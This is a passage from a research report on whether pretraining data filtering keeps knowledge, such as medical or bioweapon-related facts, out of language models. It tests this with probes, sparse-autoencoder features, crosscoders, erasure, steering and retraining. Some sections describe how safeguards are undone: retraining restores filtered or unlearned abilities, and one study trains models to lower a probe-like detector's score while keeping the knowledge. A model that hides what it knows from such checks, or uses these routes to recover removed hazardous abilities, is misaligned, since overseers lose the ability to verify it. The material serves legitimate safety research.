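| Coherent pattern, inaccurate description | 22 | 11% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate description | 23 | 11.5% |

The last two rows matter most to a researcher looking for medical features. Even when a feature had a clear pattern, its description was wrong about half the time, so a search that used only the descriptions could miss a clear medical feature. This is a reason to rank features by their activations as well.

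These figures may be worse than those of a typical search. They come from one layer of one model, and good features were more common near the start of the dictionary. Meng and colleagues link this to the SAE's Matryoshka design, which trains the earlier features to reconstruct the activations without the later ones. Rathi and Radford used a cut-off that was meant to remove poor descriptions, so the figures don't mean that most of their 600 medical features were mislabelled. The cut-off may also have removed good medical features with bad descriptions.

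Meng and colleagues propose another way to name a feature: they add its direction to a language model's activations and fine-tune the later layers to describe it in words. Descriptions from their default version, built on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with the existing ones for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. The existing descriptions had passed automatic quality checks but could still be wrong. The method also works on features from smaller models, using a learned mapping between models. It would need careful use on a filtered model, because the describing model has medical knowledge and its descriptions might include medical meaning that a direction doesn't have in the filtered model.

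A feature can have a correct label and still fail to activate on some text that fits the label. Tian and colleagues measured this in an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They collected 15 passages that activated a feature, had GPT-4.1-mini write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. This share is the feature's *sensitivity*.

Of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, all but 82 (about 6%) fired on more than half of the new passages, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Human judges who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83% of the passages that activated it. These rates are close, so poor imitation explains few of the failures.

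The 6% figure may be too optimistic for a filtered concept. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. In the largest SAEs, these rules removed 79% of features. A medical feature in an SAE trained on filtered text would probably fire too rarely to be included, and there are no sensitivity figures for the excluded features.

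### A model trained only on nineteenth-century novels

In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small eight-layer language model on an unusually narrow corpus of about 7.6 million tokens, made up of 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. To search for features, they then trained one SAE per layer on the same novels, which corresponds to training SAEs on the filtered corpus.

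The researchers wrote 665 short prompts and labelled them with 11 themes, such as marriage, wealth and duty. "His wife" counts as marriage and as both genders. They kept features that fired strongly on 5 to 150 prompts, then ranked them for each theme by *average precision*, which is high if a feature responds most strongly to prompts with that theme. A random ordering of the prompts would score roughly the share of prompts that have the theme.

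The number of selective features rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh. The best one detected male gender with an average precision of 0.74, but the mean across features was only 0.22 to 0.27, depending on the layer. Across all layers, female gender was the main theme of 121 features, marriage of 80, and scandal of just one. Scandal does appear in these novels, so it would be wrong to conclude from the lack of features that the corpus doesn't contain it. Mahran and Simbeck suggest that broad themes like scandal are hard to capture in a short prompt, so the test may have missed features for it.

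The study did not look for anything absent from the novels, and it had no otherwise identical model trained on a broader corpus for comparison. Still, the model would be easy to search this way because its weights are public and its GPT-2 tokenizer has tokens for many modern words. A researcher could retrain the SAEs on a mixture of the novels and modern text, then look for features that respond to television or computers. A feature that responded to both, and to most other modern words, would indicate unfamiliarity rather than any particular concept.

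### Comparing a filtered model with its twin

A brief literature search found no published work that uses SAE features to compare a filtered model with its unfiltered twin. The experiment looks feasible, though. The simplest version would train an SAE on each model with the same text, which should include the forget domain.

The researcher couldn't match the features in the two dictionaries and simply attribute the unmatched ones to the filter. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs trained on the same model and data, but from different random starting weights, can differ greatly. For SAEs with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across random starts. If a filtered model and its twin also shared 30%, the filter might have had no effect. The researcher would need several SAEs per model and should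 compare something more stable, such as how well each SAE's best medical feature detects new medical passages.

A *crosscoder* avoids matching dictionaries by learning one dictionary for both models. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* describes the method: *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the code for a token x as

f(x) = ReLU(W_A a_A(x) + W_B a_B(x) + b)

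where a_A and a_B are the activations of the two models and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature k has one direction for reconstructing model A, d_A, and another for model B, d_B. Training reduces the reconstruction error for both models, together with a penalty on the lengths of these directions. If A is the twin and B is the filtered model, a useful summary of a feature is

r = ‖d_B‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

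A value near 0.5 means the feature appears about equally in both models' activations, and a value near 0 means it appears almost entirely in the twin's. The two models' activations should first be put on the same scale.

The search would take modest compute for small models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared a language model's representations at different stages of pretraining. Training a crosscoder on two stages took about six hours on one GPU and used about 400 million tokens. The paper repeated the training with three random seeds and measured how much a model's loss changed when the crosscoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations. A study of filtering could use the same checks.

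Rathi and Radford's probe results suggest that a token-filtered model and its unfiltered twin should share a broad feature for medical text, while features that separate neurology from infectious disease should appear mainly in the twin. With document filtering, the two models should share more of these finer features. The researcher would also need to count features found only in the twin for subjects the filter left alone, such as law, and repeat the comparison with two unfiltered models trained from different random weights. Otherwise she might mistake ordinary differences between training runs for the effect of the filter.

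A crosscoder can miss a concept that the filtered model represents to some degree, because the length penalty may shrink a weak direction to zero. It can also appear to find a concept that the filtered model lacks, because the code f depends on both models. A medical feature may fire because of the twin's activations alone, and d_B then captures whatever the filtered model's activations have in common on those passages, which might only be a response to unfamiliar words. To rule this out, the researcher could train a new encoder on only the filtered model's activations and test whether it can predict when the feature fires.

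Protein models may be an even better place to start than the medical models or the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes models trained with and without filtering at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their tokens are essentially amino acids, which viral and non-viral proteins share, so a model trained without viral proteins is still trained on every ordinary token. If it has a feature for viral proteins, that feature can't be detecting unfamiliar tokens, though it might be detecting unfamiliar sequences.

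One version of the filter removed only viral proteins, and another also removed their close relatives from other organisms. If a viral feature appears in a model trained with the narrower filter but not in one trained with the broader filter, the first model probably learned it from those relatives. Retroviruses are the obvious family to search for, since they accounted for most of the measured loss in the largest model under the narrower filter.

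### What a feature adds to a successful probe

A topic probe can do well by memorising a vocabulary list from its labels. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so a medical feature that holds up on new text is good evidence that medical passages share something in the activations. Researchers can also read the passages that activate the feature, which makes it easier to find out what they share. If the feature fires on both drug names and rare minerals, that suggests it tracks unfamiliarity rather than medicine, which would be much harder to tell from a probe's accuracy.

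A feature says little about knowledge, however. Even a clean feature for infectious disease would not show that the model knows how any disease spreads, and the SAE might have learned the feature from input words that later layers ignore. What a search result means therefore depends on the same search in the twin and in an untrained network:

| Filtered model | Unfiltered twin | Untrained network | Likely meaning |
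|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | Not found | The permitted text taught the model to distinguish medical passages |
| Found | Found | Found | The feature may depend on vocabulary alone |
| Not found | Found | Not found | The filter weakened the feature or spread it over several others |
| Not found | Not found | Not found | The search was too weak to test the filter |

When a feature search fails but a topic probe succeeds, Smith and colleagues' test on reconstructed activations can help explain why. The researcher fits the probe on the filtered model's activations and again on the SAE's reconstruction of them. If accuracy drops sharply on the reconstruction, the SAE lost the information, and the missing feature is not evidence about the model. If accuracy stays high, the information survived but is probably spread over many features, and a probe on the 20 or 100 highest-ranked features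 may recover it.

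## Tests beyond the probe: intervention, information in the prompt and retraining

Probes and feature searches don't change the model, so they can only show what a researcher can extract from its activations. To find out whether the model can use that information, researchers have to change something and observe the result. They can edit the activations, put the missing information in the prompt, or retrain the model on the subject that was filtered out.

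### Erasing what a probe can read

If a model uses some property of the text, deleting that property from its activations should make the model worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property to the activations at one layer.
2. Delete the direction that the probe uses. If w is that direction scaled to length 1, each activation h becomes h − (w·h)w.
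3. Fit a new probe to what is left and delete its direction too. Repeat until the latest probe scores within one percentage point of always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure how well it now does its task.

Deleting directions can damage a network regardless of what those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. As another control, they gave the network the true labels back and retrained its output layer. If performance returns, losing the labels is enough to explain the damage.

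They tested six properties on BERT, with word prediction as the task. Before any edit, BERT got 94% of words right.

| Property | Directions deleted | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Words right after erasure | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
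| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to which information BERT used to predict words. The probes for phrase boundaries beat guessing by about 25 points, yet erasing the boundary information did not hurt word prediction. The probe for named entities (people, places and so on) beat guessing by only 7 points, but erasing that information lowered word prediction accuracy by 11 points. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word prediction accuracy, though six properties are too few to rule one out.

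The top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage. The results in the bottom rows depend on the task. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it could do well by copying it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, slightly more than random deletion did.

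Newer methods delete less. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that the repeated deletion above also makes random changes to the activations, and that two alternatives are more precise. For a two-way label such as medical or non-medical, mean projection removes a single direction δ, the difference between the average activations of the two classes:

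h′ = h − ((δ·h) / (δ·δ)) δ

The two averages are then equal, so a linear probe cannot detect the concept in the data used for the fit. LEACE does the same while changing the activations as little as possible on average.

### Readable information and changed behaviour

Making a property unreadable is different from changing what a model writes. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, an October 2026 study, examined both in three chat models and for traits such as flattery and humour. They used a *conceptor*, a filter fitted to the activations a model produces when it shows a trait. They applied its complement, which shrinks the directions in which those activations vary most. A direction with variance λ is multiplied by

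1 / (1 + α²λ)

where α sets the filter's strength. This factor can be small but never zero, so the edit is reversible. If the filter shrinks a direction to a tenth of its size, a new probe can multiply its weight by ten. Newly fitted probes indeed scored 89.3% on average both before and after filtering, with chance at 50%. Removing one direction with LEACE cut their accuracy to 66.3%, while removing a random one made no difference. LEACE probably left some signal on new examples because Razdan and Balamurugan fitted it on only 120.

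They also generated text with two versions of an edit that were identical except that one left out the filter. Both versions are reversible, so a probe could recover the trait equally well from either, but 285 of 480 pairs of replies differed. The filter had no consistent effect on how strongly the replies expressed the trait, with average differences from −4.75 to 5.25 on a 100-point scale. Behaviour can therefore change while a probe's score stays the same. Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate text after using LEACE, so they cannot say how the drop in probe accuracy would have affected the replies.

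Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this missing case in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* They replaced parts of Gemma 2 2B with transcoders, which are related to SAEs and use sparse features to imitate a component's output. They traced which features influenced a toxicity probe and which influenced the model's next token. Deleting the features that influenced only the probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Deleting the features that influenced only the next token changed that token every time and barely affected the probe.

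This separation is partly a result of the selection, because Palit and colleagues chose each group for its lack of influence on the other outcome. Some features affected both outcomes. Deleting these lowered the probe's score by 66 and changed the next token in 38% of prompts, so the model did use some of what the probe detected. The overlap was larger for truthfulness.

### Steering a filtered model

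Erasure is awkward to apply to a filtered model because an exam score already at chance has no room to fall. A researcher who erased the medical direction from one of Rathi and Radford's models would have to measure something the model can do, such as predicting the ordinary words in medical documents. Another option is to measure refusals of health questions, which the model trained with replacement had learned to give. If erasing the medical direction stopped the refusals and erasing a random one did not, the model would be using the distinction that the probe detects, even though it lacks medical knowledge.

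Amplifying the medicine direction in a filtered model may supply knowledge the model lacked, whereas steering a model away from toxicity suppresses something it already does. A vector copied from the unfiltered twin while it processes a question may contain the answer, but a single vector added to every prompt can't hold the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. If adding that one vector made the filtered model name the right drug for many different diseases, the facts were probably already in its weights, which would mean the filter had failed.

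The push can also improve a score without revealing any knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues optimised changes to the activations of filtered models on 32 questions about the forget domain, then tested the changes on other questions. They were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The team suspects that the models had picked up general tricks for multiple-choice tests. An unsuccessful push is also hard to interpret, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or pushed so hard that everything else was disrupted.

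### What filtered biology models know without help

O'Brien and colleagues also ran the other two kinds of test on these 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which were higher-quality text, including many scientific papers and practice questions. The filters targeted *proxy knowledge*, facts that relate to biological weapons but are not dangerous in themselves.

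One model had a strong filter, which used only the blocklist. Another had a weaker filter, which used a classifier to readmit some documents the blocklist had flagged, but only for the last 50 billion tokens. Chance is 25% in every row below except the last, which averages four general tests.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
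| Questions that are easy to guess | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Questions that are harder to guess | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Answers rated one at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The easy questions are the 405 that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, filtering cut the model's lead over chance by about half, from 18 points to 9 or 10. When the models rated answers one at a time, the lead almost disappeared.

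The filtered models' remaining lead on the harder questions may come from giveaways that the three other models missed, general biology knowledge that helped rule out implausible options, or facts in documents the filter let through. The same factors could explain an answer probe scoring a few points above chance on these models.

Filtering could also have lowered the scores by removing practice with the test format, since biology exam questions tend to contain blocklisted terms. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after applying the blocklist to the documents. Both models gained about 2 points on the harder questions, and the gap between them stayed at just under 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of it.

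The unfiltered model had fairly limited knowledge. Six other open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between 61% and 72% on the full test. Filtering can remove less knowledge from a weak model, so its effect could differ in a stronger one.

### Supplying the missing information

A filtered model that lacks a fact may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They then asked the filtered and unfiltered models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when given the abstract.

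This is what one would expect of a model that retained a concept without the facts that go with it. Such a model can recognise that a passage is about a virus, work out which virus "the pathogen" in the question refers to, and take the answer from the passage. A topic probe could also succeed on it, because the model retains the concept. The blocklist filter keeps documents that mention only one listed term, so the models had some opportunity to learn what kind of thing the listed terms refer to.

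It is unclear how much biology the models needed to answer the questions when they had the abstract. The main text of *Deep Ignorance* describes the questions as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but according to the instructions in its appendix, they should also require solid background knowledge. If the abstract stated the answer, the models would have needed only general reading ability.

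A researcher could replace the names of organisms and proteins with invented ones, in both the abstracts and the questions, to test whether the filtered models rely only on reading ability or also on what they learned about the real names. Their scores would fall if that knowledge was helping them and stay the same if it wasn't.

Putting the information in the prompt also distinguishes missing facts from disrupted processing. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's activations on forget-domain text. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract in the prompt, because the safeguard interferes with reading about the subject. Models with both safeguards also did badly. None of the models resisted retraining combined with access to the abstracts.

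Token filtering might produce a different result from document filtering. Many medical words in a supplied passage would be almost new to a model trained with replacement, which could make the passage harder for it to use. Rathi and Radford's models would be suitable for testing this.

The practical importance of the result depends on how easy the information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can retrieve the passage, a person could use that tool without the model. They also see a use for filtered models that developers host on their own servers, since they could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

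### How much retraining an ability takes

Retraining distinguishes suppressed abilities from absent ones because a model needs less new text to recover a suppressed ability than to learn an absent one. Hermann Ebbinghaus applied similar reasoning to human memory in 1885, when he measured how much faster he could relearn lists of syllables he had forgotten.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training, which other researchers had usually undone within several hundred steps. They call their safeguards useful but not unbreakable, and acknowledge that 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the original training data, is not a large amount. The retraining text came from 24,453 papers,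 while the strong filter had removed about 34 million web documents, though many of those had little to do with the target subject.

Rathi and Radford compared filters with unlearning directly. They retrained models on medical text until their loss matched the unfiltered twin's. The unlearned model had gone through RMU. These are the results for the 1.8-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Medical text needed, relative to the unlearned model |
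|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times |
| Loss masking | 3 times |
| Replacement | 13 times |

The unlearned model needed 13 times fewer tokens than the one trained with replacement, but document filtering was only slightly more durable than unlearning. Most documents in the filtered corpus still contained medical words, so the model trained on it had probably already learned a good deal that helped in retraining. Whether an ability is absent or suppressed therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and filtering the data doesn't guarantee that the ability is fully absent.

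A model's loss before retraining poorly predicted how long recovery would take. The unlearned model began with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but it improved almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually. As models grew, the retraining they needed shrank as a share of their original training, and it shrank fastest for unlearned models. If this difference continues to grow, filtering's advantage over unlearning will increase with scale.

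The factor of 13 may overstate how well replacement kept medical knowledge out of the model, because the model's loss also stays high until retraining undoes its tendency to avoid medical words. Tracking exam scores during retraining would better show how quickly the knowledge returns.

Unlearning also causes damage that retraining may have to repair. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of a model's loss to its weights. After RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, the change was 7.1% on hazardous text, 6.0% on text the model was supposed to retain from the same fields, and 0.2% on general text. Part of an unlearned model's retraining may therefore restore neighbouring subjects. If so, the medical knowledge returned even faster than the comparison suggests.

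Filtering adds much less resistance to retraining when the target is a tendency rather than a fact. O'Brien and colleagues took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and trained both to comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant, which fits their hypothesis about facts and tendencies.

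### What retraining teaches

Any model will get better at medicine if it trains on enough medical text, so improvement after retraining doesn't by itself show that the model had the ability before. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the model on facts that the retraining text leaves out. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a protocol from Deeb and Roger in which researchers retrain an unlearned model on 80% of the facts it was meant to forget and test it on the other 20%. If the facts are independent, the retraining text doesn't contain the answers to the test, so a large improvement suggests that the answers were already in the model.

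Better guessing can still raise the score. When O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the training data, the models often scored higher on the forget domain than with filtering alone, even though false documents should not teach correct facts. The researchers suspect that the documents made biological concepts more familiar, helping the models exploit weaknesses in the tests.

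A better control is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, did this with models that had learned and then unlearned facts about invented authors. Their reference model had trained on the same data without those authors. They retrained every model on some of the authors and tested it on others. They then subtracted the reference model's recovery rate from each unlearned model's, which left the recovery that new learning could not explain.

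Such a reference is also useful for probes. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, a probe identified an unlearned class of images 46% of the time under the unlearning method that came closest to matching a network trained without that class. Scores of 70% to 83% under three other methods were therefore better evidence of leftover information than a comparison with zero would suggest.

A reference is harder to find for a filtered model, since that model is itself supposed to lack the knowledge. A researcher could retrain two other models alongside it, one built with a much stricter filter and one that had learned the subject and then unlearned it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strictly filtered model needs 200 million tokens of retraining to reach a given exam score and the unlearned model needs 10 million. If the model being tested needed 150 million, it would be missing most of what the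 strict filter removed. If it needed 20 million, it would have kept much of that knowledge, even if its exam score before retraining was at chance.

### Probes and the speed of relearning

Fitting a probe takes much less compute than retraining a model, so it would be useful to know whether a probe's score predicts how quickly retraining restores an ability. A search for this report found no published study that tests this with linear probes on filtered models.

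Rathi and Radford ran probes and retraining tests on the same series of models but did not relate the results. Their topic probe seems to be a poor predictor of how much retraining a model needs. At the largest sizes it worked almost equally well on all the filtered models, yet the models trained with replacement needed nearly nine times as much retraining as the document-filtered ones. The within-domain probe looks more promising, because it did better on document-filtered models, which were also the quickest to retrain. But they ran that probe only on the smallest models, and a handful of filters is too few to establish a correlation.

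The closest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who examined 398 unlearned models. They gave each model questions that pointed to a forgotten author without naming them, and considered only the questions for which the model did not produce the name. They then checked whether the name was nevertheless close to the surface in the middle and later layers, using a *Jacobian lens*:

z = W · norm(J h)

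Here h is an activation, J is a matrix that approximates the average effect of the later layers, and W is the model's output matrix. The result z ranks every token in the vocabulary, and the name counted as accessible if part of it was among the top ten. Like a linear probe, the lens assigns each token a direction, but it needs no labels. If A is the share of questions with an accessible name, the model's score is

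(A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

so that 0 matches the model that never learned about the authors and 1 matches the model before unlearning.

The median score was 0.69. Models with higher scores needed fewer retraining steps to recover (rank correlation −0.70). Scores correlated less strongly with the number of extra facts recovered (0.35), and this correlation fell to 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, for which a developer would most want a prediction. The lens was also no better than guessing at predicting which facts would return (AUROC 0.504, compared with 0.5 for guessing).

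Song and colleagues then trained models to lower this score directly. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that came back after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the names harder for the lens to detect without removing the knowledge. Filtering doesn't train a model against a probe, but if a developer tried many filters and released the model with the lowest probe score, that score could be low partly because the probe had missed some of the model's knowledge.
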